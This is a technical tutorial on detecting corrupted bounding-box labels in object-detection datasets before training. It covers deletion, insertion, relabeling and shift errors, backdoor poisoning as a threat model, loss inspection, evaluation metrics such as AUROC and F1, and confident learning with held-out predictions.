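# Automated detection of corrupted bounding boxes before detector training

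## Corrupted boxes and the audit before training

An object detector is a program, now almost always a neural network, that finds the objects in an image and marks each with a rectangle, called a bounding box, and a class such as "car" or "pedestrian". It learns from images that people have labeled by hand with boxes and classes. Large training sets contain hundreds of thousands of images, so some of the labels are wrong. Most of these errors are accidents, but someone with access to the data can also falsify labels so that the trained detector fails in a way that suits them. An audit before training tries to catch both kinds of error. Software scores the labels by how doubtful they look, and people check the most doubtful ones.

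### One street scene

A box label is a rectangle drawn around an object in an image, together with the object's class name. For example, a frame from a camera behind a windscreen, 1280 pixels wide and 720 high, might show a parked car, a pedestrian stepping off the curb, a bicycle leaning on a post and a traffic light. An annotator would draw a rectangle around each object and give it a class, producing four box labels.

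A detector run on the same frame returns predicted boxes, each with a confidence score between 0 and 1. The score is the model's estimate of the probability that the box holds an object of the named class. Researchers compare a prediction with a box label by computing the intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If the label on the car measures 200 by 100 pixels and the predicted box is the same size but sits 50 pixels further right, the two share 15,000 pixels and together cover 25,000, so the IoU is 0.6. IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes.

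Detectors tend to produce several overlapping boxes for one object. Non-maximum suppression keeps the box with the highest score and discards the others that overlap it strongly. In a two-stage detector, such as Faster R-CNN, the first stage proposes regions that probably contain an object, and the second stage adjusts each region's box and chooses its class. One-stage detectors, such as the YOLO family, do both at once.

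### Four corruptions

The labels of this frame can be wrong in four ways. In a deletion, the pedestrian has no box, either because someone removed it or because nobody drew it. In an insertion, a box labeled "pedestrian" lies on an empty stretch of road. In a relabeling, the box fits the car but has the class "bicycle". In a shift, the car's box has the right class but the wrong position or size.

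The literature has no common names for these four errors. *Identifying Label Errors in Object Detection Datasets by Loss Inspection* (Schubert, Kahl and colleagues, 2023) simulates all four and gives them its own short names. *ObjectLab* (Tkachenko, Thyagarajan and Mueller, 2023) presents a scoring tool that covers three. *Combating noisy labels in object detection datasets* (Chachuła, Łyskawa and colleagues, 2022) presents Confident Learning for Object Detection (CLOD), a method that covers all four. The most recent names come from *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026), for which people re-annotated four well-known datasets.

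| Corruption | Schubert and colleagues | Tkachenko and colleagues | Chachuła and colleagues | Penquitt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | drop | overlooked | missing | missing |
| Insertion | spawn | no category | spurious | no category |
| Relabeling | flip | swapped | mislabeled | classification error |
| Shift | shift | badly located | mislocated | misaligned |

The two empty cells in the insertion row matter for security because an attacker can insert boxes. Tkachenko and colleagues report that they found no superfluous boxes in the datasets they examined, and their score does not explicitly penalize a box label that has no matching prediction. Leaving out that penalty may be reasonable when annotators are honest.

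The four types in the table also overlap. When Schubert and colleagues simulate a shift, they redraw the box so that its IoU with the original is between 0.4 and 0.7. If they moved the box much further, it would no longer mark the car, and the edit would amount to a deletion plus an insertion. In real driving footage, they found a "car" label on a bus, which can be read either as an inserted car and a deleted bus or as one box with the wrong class and outline.

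### Why deletion is special

A method can check inserted, relabeled and shifted boxes one by one because they are all in the label file. A deleted box is not in the file, so a method has to propose a box for the unlabeled object, such as a pedestrian, before scoring the object. These proposals usually come from a detector's predictions.

ObjectLab computes its scores for badly located and swapped boxes once per annotated box, but its score for overlooked objects once per confident predicted box. CLOD groups overlapping labels and predictions into clusters, and treats a cluster with predictions but no label as a possible deletion. A method that checks only existing labels cannot find deletions, so one such method in Schubert and colleagues' comparison missed them all.

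Proposing boxes has drawbacks. If the auditor model (the detector whose output is used to score the labels) fails to predict the pedestrian, it can't flag the missing label. There are also more candidates to check. On the driving images that Schubert and colleagues used for testing, the method restricted to existing labels had 17,064 candidates, while the methods that could find deletions had more than 80,000. On randomly disturbed labels, CLOD caught nearly 80% of the bad boxes of the other types while wrongly flagging fewer than one in ten good boxes, but to catch the same share of deletions it had to flag about three in ten good boxes.

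### Accidents, simulations and attacks

Natural errors, the mistakes annotators make unintentionally, are hard to study because nobody has a list of them. Tkachenko and colleagues used 2,171 images that two other groups had re-annotated from COCO, a large public collection of everyday photographs. They counted an image as mislabeled when the two new annotations agreed with each other but not with the original, and inspected the image themselves when comparing the three versions was inconclusive. Penquitt and colleagues collected new boxes and asked at least eleven people to name the object in each. Even with new annotations, whether a missing box is an error depends partly on the dataset's labeling rules, which may, for example, exempt distant cars.

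Simulated errors avoid the problem because researchers start with labels they assume are correct, change some at random, and so know exactly which are wrong. Schubert and colleagues corrupted a fifth of the labels, split equally among the four error types. How the errors are simulated affects how hard they are to detect. Schubert and colleagues inserted boxes by copying the position and class of a box from another image, so an inserted car appears where cars usually are. Chachuła and colleagues instead added boxes of random size and class, which are presumably easier to spot.

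In deliberate corruption, an attacker changes the training data to alter what the trained detector does. *BadDet* (Chan, Dong and colleagues, 2022) describes attacks that paste a small pattern, called the trigger, into an image and add, rename or remove boxes. The trained detector behaves normally until the trigger appears in an image it processes.

Random errors are scattered across classes and locations, so a model learns little from them beyond general imprecision. An attacker's errors follow a rule that the model is meant to learn. An auditor model trained on the same data may learn that rule too, in which case its predictions will agree with the corrupted labels. This is inferred from how the attacks work, not measured, but it is reason enough not to assume that success rates on simulated errors apply to attacks.

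### What each side has to work with

In the threat model of Chan and colleagues, the attacker changes a small share of a dataset's images and labels before publishing it, and has no access to training. The poisoning rate is the share of images changed. Because this attacker controls pixels as well as labels, they can paste in any trigger. An annotation contractor who receives images and returns a file of boxes can change only the labels, so any trigger must be something the images already contain, such as a particular kind of vehicle.

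Auditors also differ in what data they have, and in the poorest case they have only the suspect data. For this case, Tkachenko and colleagues split the images into five parts, train a copy of the detector on four of them, predict on the fifth, and repeat until every image has a held-out prediction, meaning one from a model that was not trained on that image. This prevents a model from repeating a label it has memorized, but each copy still learns from any corrupted labels in the four parts it trains on.

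An auditor who has some images with trusted labels can train a model on those instead. Schubert and colleagues tested both situations, training one auditor model on unaltered labels and another after corrupting a fifth of the labels. Their unaltered set had 12,454 driving images, though, which is more than most people would call a small trusted set. A third option is to use an outside model. Penquitt and colleagues took most of their predictions from Grounding DINO, a general-purpose detector that accepts class names as text and needs no training on the labels under audit.

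### From score to repair

An audit follows the same steps whichever scoring method it uses. The software scores each candidate and sorts the candidates by score. In ObjectLab a low score means a doubtful label, while in loss-based methods a high score does. Candidates past a set threshold become flags, which are entries on the list for human review. Reviewers check the flags, and someone corrects or removes the bad labels.

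ObjectLab combines the scores of all boxes in an image into one score, so it flags whole images and the reviewer still has to find the error. CLOD scores individual boxes. A precision of 50% therefore means a different amount of review work for each method.

The threshold should depend on how many flagged boxes people can check. Chachuła and colleagues set theirs at the point in the score distribution where the number of boxes starts to climb steeply. On COCO this left 25,144 boxes to review, 2.8% of the total. Schubert and colleagues took only the 200 worst candidates per dataset.

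The right repair depends on the type of corruption. In *Confident Learning for Object Detection under Model Constraints*, Yu, Xuan and colleagues (2026) describe an algorithm that automatically corrects the labels for a weed detector. It removes inserted boxes, replaces the class of relabeled boxes, replaces the rectangle of shifted boxes with the predicted one, and fills in a deleted box with the predicted box if its confidence exceeds 0.9. They also warn that automatic correction in general can amplify existing errors when the model is unreliable. The risk looks worse after an attack, because a model that has learned the attacker's rule could "repair" correct labels to match it. Yu and colleagues' recognition tests used injected noise at rates of 5, 10 and 20%, which doesn't test that case. The obvious safeguard is to have a person review flagged errors before they are repaired.

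### Measuring an audit

Suppose a dataset contains 80 corrupted boxes, and the audit raises 50 flags, of which 20 are right. Precision is the share of flags that are right, here 20 of 50, or 0.4. Recall is the share of corrupted boxes that the flags catch, 20 of 80, or 0.25. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which comes to about 0.31. All three change with the threshold, and papers often report the maximum F1, the value at the most favorable threshold. An auditor in practice does not know where that threshold lies.

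Researchers must choose what counts as a correct flag. Schubert and colleagues accept a proposed box if its IoU with the corrupted one is at least 0.3. Penquitt and colleagues use a threshold of 0.1, reasoning that an approximate location is enough for a human reviewer.

Neither precision nor recall means much alone. Penquitt and colleagues tried flagging every prediction that matched no existing label. Recall exceeded 98% on all four datasets, but precision was between 0.4% and 2.1%, so a reviewer would have had to check 48 or more flags for each real error. They conclude that the task is to prioritize labels for review so that the bad ones come early in the list.

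Three further measures judge the list as a whole or its top:

- **Precision at 100** is the share of real errors among the 100 most suspicious candidates.
- **Average precision** is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the threshold moves. The same term also describes how well a detector finds objects; its mean over all classes is the detector's mAP. A paper on label errors may use both senses on one page.
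- **AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen corrupted candidate ranks as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, write it as one minus the average false positive rate, where the false positive rate is the share of good candidates above the threshold and the average runs over thresholds set at the score of each corrupted candidate.

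AUROC can be high even when the ranked list is nearly useless to a reviewer. Suppose 100 of 50,000 candidates are corrupted, and 2% of the good ones (998) rank above all the corrupted ones, with the rest below. Every corrupted candidate then outranks 98% of the good ones, so the AUROC is 0.98. But the reviewer has to check 998 good labels before reaching the first bad one, so precision at 100 is zero. Finding all the corrupted candidates takes 1,098 checks, at a precision of 9%. The maximum F1 is 0.17 and the average precision is about 0.05. If there were only 100 good candidates, again with 2% ranked above the corrupted ones, the AUROC would still be 0.98, but precision at full recall would be 98%.

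*Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems* (2024) gives the general relation. With π for the share of candidates that are corrupted,

precision = recall × π / (recall × π + false positive rate × (1 − π)).

AUROC depends only on recall and the false positive rate, so π does not affect it. When π is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first.

Published results show that a high AUROC can accompany a much lower F1. In the driving images of Schubert and colleagues, about 3,400 of more than 80,000 candidates were simulated errors. Their best AUROC on these images was 0.963, with a maximum F1 of 0.566. For insertions alone, with an auditor model trained on corrupted labels, one configuration reached an AUROC of 0.903 and a maximum F1 of 0.074.

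The formula also limits what one can conclude from simulations. The CLOD tests corrupted 20% of the boxes. At that share, a recall of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.1, roughly what Chachuła and colleagues report for the types other than deletion, would mean that two in three flagged boxes were actually corrupted. If an attacker changed only 0.5% of the boxes and both rates stayed the same, precision would fall to about 4%.

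McDermott and colleagues show that average precision is not always a better measure than AUROC when errors are rare, although many papers say it is. Average precision gives more credit for fixing ranking mistakes near the top of the list, whereas AUROC credits all of them equally, and the better choice depends on how much harm different mistakes do. A team cleaning up natural errors on a fixed budget cares about the top of the list. When a miss does far more harm than a false alarm, McDermott and colleagues argue, the measure should favor positives with low scores. An audit against attack can be such a case, since the most harmful corrupted boxes may rank far down the list, and a high average precision on natural errors does not show that the audit would catch them.

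## Scoring boxes by the detector's loss

Training a detector means adjusting its weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures the difference between its predictions and the labels. Training software usually adds up the loss over all boxes in a batch of images, because training needs only the total. Loss inspection, which Schubert and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a trained detector to calculate the loss separately for every box. A well-trained detector has a low loss on most labels, so the boxes with the highest loss go to the top of the review list.

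### Two kinds of loss

The classification loss for a label with class c is the cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to c and the logarithm is natural. Suppose the parked car from the street scene is labeled "car" and the model gives "car" a probability of 0.95. The loss is then 0.05. If the label is instead "bicycle" and the model gives that class a probability of 0.01, the loss is 4.6. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so one confident disagreement between the model and the label can outweigh many small ones.

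The regression loss compares the position and size of the predicted box with those of the labeled box. It uses the smooth-L1 formula, which grows with the square of a small error and in proportion to a large one. Slightly misplaced boxes therefore add very little to the loss.

A two-stage detector computes both losses in each stage. The first stage has only two classes, "object" and "background", and the probability it assigns to "object" is the objectness score. The second stage predicts the real class and a more exact rectangle.

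### From image to ranked list

For each image, the method of Schubert and colleagues runs as follows:

1. The first stage proposes boxes. Each receives a first-stage loss, the sum of its objectness loss and its regression loss, computed exactly as in training.
2. The software adds the given labels to the proposals. A detector proposes nothing on an empty stretch of road, so without this step an inserted pedestrian there would have no candidate box.
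3. Non-maximum suppression keeps the overlapping box with the highest loss instead of the highest confidence, so the most doubtful box in each cluster survives.
4. The second stage adjusts the remaining boxes and assigns class probabilities. Each box receives a second-stage loss, again classification plus regression.
5. After another round of suppression by loss, the two losses added together are the candidate's score.

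The choice of threshold after each stage affects which errors the method can find. In the benchmark settings, the method removes first-stage proposals with an objectness score below 0.25, so an unlabeled pedestrian becomes a candidate only if the detector gives some box around them at least that score. The method applies no confidence threshold after the second stage. Detectors usually apply one to suppress weak predictions, but Schubert and colleagues note that even a threshold of 0.0001 would remove most of the candidates that reveal insertions, because the detector's confidence in those boxes is close to zero.

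### Which term rises

Deleting a label raises the objectness loss. If the detector finds the unlabeled pedestrian and gives the box a score of 0.98, the training target is still "background", to which the model assigns a probability of 0.02, so the loss is 3.9. With the label in place, the loss would have been 0.02. The regression terms add nothing because there is no labeled rectangle to compare with.

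An insertion, a labeled box where there is no object, raises the classification loss in both stages. If the box covers empty road, the objectness score should be near zero even though the box is labeled as an object. In the second stage, Schubert and colleagues expect the model to spread its probability almost evenly over the classes, which gives a loss of about 2.3 for ten classes.

Relabeling a box affects only the second-stage loss. A car labeled "bicycle" is still an object in the right place, so the first-stage loss stays small. The second-stage loss is high because the detector gives "bicycle" a low probability.

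Shifting a box raises the regression loss in both stages. This increase is the weakest of the four signals, at least on difficult images, because the detector's own boxes are imprecise too. If its boxes are typically off by as much as the shifted labels, the regression loss is no higher for a shifted label than for a good one.

### When the losses separate

Schubert and colleagues support the method with Proposition 1, which gives conditions under which every wrong class label has a higher cross-entropy loss than every correct one. The proposition assumes that each object has one true class out of C, that its label is wrong with probability q, and that a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other C − 1 classes. It also assumes that the errors do not depend on what the image shows, and that training labels and audited labels contain errors of the same kind.

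The proposition also assumes that, given enough data, the model's predicted probabilities come close to the real frequencies of the labels, including incorrect labels. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, which is zero when they are identical, must average less than some small ε over images, with probability 1 − δ over the choice of training data.

Now choose a tolerance κ greater than zero. If

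q < (C − 1)/C × (1 − 2κ),

then

loss of a correct label < −log(1 − q − κ) < −log(κ + q/(C − 1)) < loss of a wrong label

for all but a share 2ε/κ² of images.

The proof uses Markov's inequality to show that the divergence exceeds κ²/2 on at most a share 2ε/κ² of the images. On the other images, by Pinsker's inequality, the model's probability for any class differs from the real frequency by less than κ. The true class has frequency 1 − q and each wrong class has frequency q/(C − 1), so the model gives the true class more than 1 − q − κ and each wrong class less than κ + q/(C − 1). Taking logarithms turns these into bounds on the loss, and the condition on q keeps the two bounds from overlapping.

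With 10 classes, 5% wrong labels and no estimation error (κ = 0), the model gives the true class a probability of 0.95, for a loss of about 0.05. Each wrong class gets 0.05/9, or 0.0056, for a loss of about 5.2. Any threshold between these two losses would separate the correct labels from the wrong ones perfectly. The condition on q also allows error rates approaching 90% when there are ten classes and κ is tiny. At 90%, the true class is no more frequent among the labels than any other class.

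Estimation error matters much more. With κ at 0.1, the bounds are still far apart, at 0.16 for correct labels and 2.2 for wrong ones, but the guarantee covers 95% of images only if ε is at most 0.00025. With κ at 0.4, ε can be as high as 0.004, but the bounds narrow to 0.60 and 0.90. Detectors on real street scenes are unlikely to be that accurate, so the proposition explains why the method can work but can't be used to predict how well it will.

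The proposition also covers only relabeling and includes nothing about box coordinates, although the abstract presents the detection of all four error types as theoretically derived. It assumes random errors, whereas human annotators confuse a van with a truck more often than with a traffic light. Some departures from this assumption do little harm. If the 5% of labels that are wrong all went to a single wrong class, the model would give that class a probability of 0.05, and the loss would be 3.0 instead of 5.2. An attack with a trigger does more harm because it breaks the assumption that errors do not depend on the image.

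### The simulated benchmark

Schubert and colleagues tested the method on two datasets. EMNIST-Det has 20,000 training images and 2,000 test images, made by pasting handwritten letters into photographs, so its labels are almost perfect by construction. BDD100k contains driving footage, from which they used only daytime scenes in clear weather, with 882 images for testing. They corrupted a fifth of the test labels, split equally among the types of error, and corrupted no label twice. The relabeling rate was therefore 5%, as in the example above.

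The auditor models were Cascade R-CNN detectors, a two-stage design that refines each box several times. Their backbone, the part of the network that extracts features from the image, was either Swin-T, a small transformer, or ResNeSt101, a larger convolutional network. Schubert and colleagues trained each version once with clean labels and once with corrupted labels, and always scored held-out images. Auditing the training set itself would require splitting it first.

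The comparison included three other ways of scoring boxes with a detector:

- **Detection score.** Candidates rank by the detector's confidence. The given labels enter only as additional proposals, so the score itself does not measure whether prediction and label agree.
- **Entropy.** Candidates rank by how evenly the model spreads its probability over the classes. An uncertain prediction counts as suspicious.
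- **Probability differential.** Zibo Hu and colleagues proposed this score in 2022 to remove wrong class labels from aerial images during training. For every label, it looks at the m predictions that overlap the label sufficiently. For each, it takes the probability of the strongest class other than the labeled one, subtracts the probability of the labeled class and adds 1. The score is the sum of these values divided by 2m.

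The probability differential ranges from 0 to 1. If one prediction overlaps the car and gives "car" 0.90 and "bicycle" 0.05, the label "bicycle" scores (1 + 0.90 − 0.05)/2, or 0.925, and the label "car" scores 0.075. The method scores only existing labels, so it misses deletions.

These are the results on BDD100k with the Swin-T backbone, for all four corruptions together:

| Auditor's training labels | Measure | Loss | Detection score | Entropy | Probability differential |
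|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | AUROC | 0.963 | 0.768 | 0.717 | 0.606 |
| Clean | Maximum F1 | 0.566 | 0.311 | 0.222 | 0.527 |
| Corrupted | AUROC | 0.922 | 0.892 | 0.694 | 0.576 |
| Corrupted | Maximum F1 | 0.360 | 0.317 | 0.183 | 0.347 |

Loss inspection scores highest in every row, but its lead depends on the measure and on the training labels. The probability differential has the lowest AUROC but the second-highest maximum F1. Schubert and colleagues attribute this contrast to the number of candidates, since a method with a fifth as many candidates has fewer chances to raise false alarms. With corrupted training labels, loss inspection and the probability differential have almost the same F1. The gap is even smaller with the ResNeSt101 backbone, where loss inspection scores 0.279 and the probability differential 0.277.

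Loss inspection performs far better than the other methods on EMNIST-Det. Its AUROC is at least 0.994 and its maximum F1 at least 0.907 whichever backbone and training labels it uses, while no other method exceeds an F1 of 0.65. But the pasted letters in EMNIST-Det are easy to detect. The Swin-T detector reaches an mAP of 98.2 there, against 52.1 on BDD100k, and a detector that rarely makes mistakes gives few correct boxes a high loss.

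#### Results by type of corruption

The BDD100k results are more uneven when split by corruption. The figures are maximum F1 for Swin-T, with the best of the other three methods named for each corruption.

| Corruption | Loss, clean training labels | Best alternative | Loss, corrupted training labels | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.418 | 0.484 (detection score) | 0.379 | 0.469 (detection score) |
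| Insertion | 0.750 | 0.508 (probability differential) | 0.180 | 0.113 (entropy) |
| Relabeling | 0.745 | 0.739 (probability differential) | 0.603 | 0.712 (probability differential) |
| Shift | 0.168 | 0.150 (entropy) | 0.127 | 0.129 (entropy) |

For deletions, confidence alone does better than the loss with this backbone. The evaluation for this type includes only candidates that match no label of the same class, so a confident prediction already conflicts with the label file, and the loss adds little. With ResNeSt101, however, the loss did better.

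Loss inspection detects shifted boxes well on EMNIST-Det, where its maximum F1 is between 0.86 and 0.92, but poorly on BDD100k, where it reaches only 0.168 even with clean training labels. About one BDD100k label in twenty is shifted, so flagging every matched box would already give an F1 of about 0.1. Schubert and colleagues conclude that loss inspection is the only one of these methods that finds all four types of error efficiently, which is fair for EMNIST-Det but too strong for BDD100k.

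The drop for insertions is the largest in the table, from 0.750 to 0.180. A detector trained on inserted car boxes may assign slightly more probability to objects on empty road, so that these boxes no longer stand out from the many correct labels with high loss. The experiment did not isolate the cause.

#### How much corruption it takes

Even a small share of bad training labels weakens the audit. Schubert and colleagues trained Swin-T on BDD100k labels with different error rates and tested each model on the same corrupted test labels. Maximum F1 fell from 0.566 with clean training labels to 0.434 at 5% corruption, 0.394 at 10% and 0.360 at 20%, so the first 5% accounted for nearly two thirds of the drop.

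The detector's mAP fell only slightly, from 52.1 with clean labels to between 50.2 and 50.4 at all three corruption rates. A team that looks only at detection accuracy would therefore have little warning that its model had become worse at finding corrupted boxes.

More training data did not help either. With clean labels, a model trained on 1,556 images reached a maximum F1 of 0.587, compared with 0.566 for one trained on all 12,454, although the first model's mAP was 7 points lower. With 20% of the labels corrupted, the smaller set gave 0.445 and the full set 0.360. Schubert and colleagues suspect that the models trained on more images overfit. They offer a similar explanation for the larger backbone, which has more capacity to fit wrong labels and whose results fall further when the training labels are corrupted.

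The clean-label result is encouraging for auditors because many teams that could not check 12,000 images could label about 1,500. But it comes from a single experiment, which used random errors and took the clean-labeled images from the same source as the images under audit.

### The top 200 on real data

Schubert and colleagues also looked for natural errors in datasets, without adding any of their own. They trained Swin-T detectors on the published training labels, scored separate test or validation images, and checked the 200 candidates with the highest loss by hand. They counted doubtful cases as false alarms. Besides BDD100k and COCO, they used KITTI, another driving dataset, and Pascal VOC, a collection of everyday photographs with 20 classes.

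| Dataset | Precision | Deletions | Insertions | Relabelings | Shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100k | 15.5% | 2 | 3 | 26 | 3 |
| KITTI | 47.5% | 0 | 75 | 4 | 17 |
| COCO | 24.5% | 1 | 14 | 18 | 17 |
| COCO, deletions only | 61.0% | 125 | – | – | – |
| VOC | 11.5% | 0 | 13 | 10 | 0 |
| VOC, deletions only | 71.5% | 175 | – | – | – |

One candidate can reveal several errors, so 143 correct flags on VOC led to 175 deletions. The 96 errors on KITTI represent fewer than 96 independent mistakes, because the images come from video and the same error often appears in several consecutive frames. A typical case is a car that keeps its label while hidden behind a bus.

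The unrestricted lists for COCO and VOC together contain only one deletion, although the reviewers noticed that deletions were the most common error in both datasets. This happens because the method's second step makes every label a candidate. For example, the detector might miss a correctly labeled pedestrian in deep shadow and give the box an objectness score of 0.02. Because the box is labeled as an object, the first-stage loss is 3.9. The second-stage loss is also high because the model classifies the box as background. A pedestrian label inserted on an empty road produces the same numbers.

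In an ordinary test of the detector, the pedestrian in the shadow would count as the detector's mistake. The loss measures only how far apart the prediction and the label are, not which of them is wrong. COCO and VOC contain many objects that are small, partly hidden or unusual, and Schubert and colleagues report that correct labels on objects the detector overlooked had losses high enough to reach the top 200.

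To find deleted labels, they removed every candidate whose IoU with a label of any class in the image was 0.3 or more. This removes all the correct labels that the detector missed, because each of those candidates is itself a label. The remaining candidates are predictions where nobody drew a box. The filter raised precision from 24.5% to 61.0% on COCO and from 11.5% to 71.5% on VOC. With the same filter, precision was 97% on a company's photographs of cars, which had labels for parts such as doors and mirrors.

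The filter removes almost everything that could reveal the other three corruptions, so it suits an auditor who already knows that deletions are the main problem. Schubert and colleagues knew this from looking at the data. Someone worried about tampering usually doesn't know which corruption to expect, and would do better to keep a separate list for each type and divide the review budget among them. The reviews also provide no estimate of recall. On VOC, reviewers checked 200 of about 265,000 candidates and didn't count the errors among the rest.

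These figures are from 2023. Penquitt and colleagues retested loss inspection on natural errors in 2026 and found it less accurate than a plain ranking by confidence on all four of their datasets, although the two rankings used different detectors.

### One-stage and transformer detectors

As published, loss inspection needs a two-stage detector. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025), in *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, compared it with two other ways of finding label errors among the pedestrians in KITTI. They could run the other two on both Cascade R-CNN and YOLOX, a one-stage detector, but loss inspection only on Cascade R-CNN.

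Kim, Munsif and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Labeling Driven Refinement of Benchmark Object Detection Datasets*, deliberately keep the two stages, using Faster R-CNN to look for errors in COCO. They argue that separate stages make it easier to tell a failure of localization from a failure of classification. They record the same four losses that Schubert and colleagues add up, but during the detector's training. They also record the size of each loss's gradient, which measures how strongly the image affects the update to the network's weights, giving eight numbers per image.

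A small network called an autoencoder learns to compress these eight numbers and restore them. It restores unusual patterns less accurately than common ones, so a large error marks the image as suspect. In the paper's experiments, a weight of 0.9 on the losses and 0.1 on the gradients worked best.

Kim and colleagues also change the regression loss to address two cases it handles badly. An ordinary regression loss ignores predictions that match no label, but a deleted label produces such predictions. They divide the loss by the number of matched boxes and multiply it by one plus the number of unmatched predictions, so an image with several unlabeled objects scores higher. When an image has labels but the detector predicts nothing, the regression loss is zero, so they replace it with the highest value seen so far in training.

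The method outputs a list of suspect images, which an automatic procedure then relabels without human review. It computes the losses on the detector's training images, so it lacks the protection that held-out images gave Schubert and colleagues.

Loss-based scoring also works on one-stage detectors, at least as a filter during training. Bhaskar, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Object Detection with Pseudo Labels from VLMs using Per-Object Co-teaching*, train two YOLOv5 detectors side by side on driving images whose boxes come from OWLv2, an error-prone general-purpose detector. In every batch, each detector computes a loss for every labeled box and selects the lowest-loss boxes for the other to learn from. The share of boxes left out rises gradually to 20%, on the idea that networks learn simple, consistent patterns first and fit wrong labels later.

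On KITTI, the filter raised mAP from 31.1 to 46.6. Discarding whole high-loss images instead of single boxes gave 39.4. YOLOv5 has three loss terms, for the rectangle, the class and objectness, and Bhaskar and colleagues tested which of them to use when choosing what to discard. The 46.6 result used the rectangle and class terms together. Adding objectness lowered it to 43.8, and objectness alone gave 36.4. They call objectness an unreliable signal because it is sensitive to the background.

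This finding does not carry over directly to an audit. The objectness term reveals deleted boxes, but the YOLO filter does not need it because it only chooses among existing boxes. The experiment also measured the final detector's accuracy, not how many of the discarded boxes were wrong. Some were probably correct labels on difficult objects. The filter also does not list the boxes it drops, so nobody can check them for suspicious patterns.

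Transformer detectors are the larger gap. The Swin-T models of Schubert and colleagues use a transformer only as the backbone, and their proposals and losses are those of an ordinary two-stage detector. DETR, the detection transformer of 2020, outputs a fixed number of predictions without region proposals or non-maximum suppression. Bhaskar and colleagues decided against using DETR because it was too slow and needed too much computing power for their purpose, and there seems to be no published version of loss inspection for it.

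DETR's training loss might reveal both missing and inserted boxes. DETR matches each label to exactly one prediction and trains all the other predictions to output "no object". An unlabeled pedestrian should therefore produce an unmatched prediction with a high "no object" loss, and an inserted box should be matched to a prediction that gives the label's class almost no probability. A correct label on an object that the detector misses would look the same as an inserted box.

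## Scoring boxes by disagreement with held-out predictions

Comparing a label with a prediction only works if the model did not learn the prediction from that label. Suppose the parked car in the street scene is labeled "bicycle" and the auditor model trained on that frame. After enough training, the model may give "bicycle" a probability of 0.95 for this car, which makes the loss 0.05, as low as for a correct label. Confident learning and its extension to boxes, CLOD, therefore compare each label with a held-out prediction.

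### Memorized labels

Neural networks can memorize almost any set of labels. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained ordinary image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with its labels replaced by random ones. Several networks reproduced every random label but did no better than guessing on new images. Networks trained on partly corrupted labels also fitted the training set perfectly, whatever the share of corrupted labels. An audit that compares labels with a network's predictions on its own training images could therefore find no disagreement, even if many of the labels are wrong.

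Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, measure how far a network has memorized one example by comparing training with and without it:

memorization = P(model predicts the given label, trained with the example) − P(model predicts the given label, trained without it).

If 95 of 100 networks trained with the frame classify the car as a bicycle, and only 1 of 100 trained without it does, the value is 0.95 − 0.01 = 0.94. Computing this by leaving out one image at a time would take millions of training runs, so Feldman and Zhang trained thousands of networks on random 70% subsets of the data. For each image, they then compared the networks trained on it with those that were not.

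On ImageNet, about 32% of the training images had a value of 0.3 or more. Some of these images were wrongly labeled, and others were correctly labeled but unusual. Held-out predictions therefore tend to disagree with correct labels on unusual objects as well as with wrong labels.

### Cross-validation

The five-part split used by Tkachenko and colleagues is an example of k-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into k parts, or folds, and trains k copies of the model, each on all the folds but a different one. With 12,000 images and four folds, each copy trains on 9,000 images and predicts on the other 3,000. Ten folds would give each copy 10,800 training images but require ten training runs instead of four.

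Random errors should rarely carry over from one fold to another. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) reports that networks that memorized the same random labels agree on the training images but differ substantially on unseen ones. Errors that follow a consistent rule, such as one tied to an attacker's trigger, do carry over if the rule is present in every fold.

Near-duplicate images cause a similar problem without an attacker. *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) argues that a network trained on several similar images memorizes the noisy label of each, so its output reproduces the mix of labels among them. If ten consecutive video frames show the same car labeled "bicycle", a random split puts some in the training folds, and the held-out predictions for the others may repeat the error. Keeping each video sequence within one fold should prevent this.

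### Confident learning

Confident learning is a method for finding wrong class labels in classification datasets, where each image has exactly one label. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang gave the method its general form in *Confident Learning* (2019). It needs only the given labels and the held-out class probabilities, so it works with any classifier.

It assumes that noise depends only on the true class:

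P(given label | true class, image) = P(given label | true class).

Under this assumption, a leopard may be more likely to be mislabeled "jaguar" than "bathtub", but the chance of each error is the same for every leopard, whether it is in full sunlight or half hidden in a tree.

The method first sets a threshold t_j for each class j, equal to the average probability that the model gives class j over all images labeled j. Classes about which the model is overconfident therefore get higher thresholds than classes to which it generally gives low probabilities. An image labeled i counts as "labeled i, truly j" if its probability for class j is at least t_j. If several classes meet their thresholds, the method chooses the one with the highest probability, and if none does, it does not count the image.

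In an example from Northcutt and colleagues, a picture of a dog is labeled "fox". The model scores the picture 0.2 for "fox", where the threshold is 0.6, and 0.9 for "dog", where the threshold is 0.8. Only the "dog" score is above its threshold, so the picture counts as a dog labeled "fox".

These counts form a table of given labels against estimated true labels, called the confident joint. The method estimates the joint distribution of given and true labels by scaling each row up to the number of images with that given label, then dividing every scaled count by the size of the dataset. For example, if 100 images are labeled "fox", and 60 are counted as foxes, 15 are counted as dogs and 25 are left uncounted, scaling the 75 counted images to 100 gives an estimate of 80 foxes and 20 dogs.

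By default, an auditor using the table flags the 15 images counted as dogs. The auditor can instead take the estimate of 20 errors and flag the 20 "fox" images with the lowest self-confidence, which is the probability the model gives to an image's existing label.

Northcutt and colleagues prove that the table identifies every error exactly under certain conditions. In the simplest case, the predicted probabilities equal the true noise rates, each class receives its own name more often than any other name, and no other class receives that name at a higher rate. The result still holds if the probabilities are off by amounts too small to push them across the thresholds. In the dog example, the model's probability for "dog" can be off by any amount less than 0.1.

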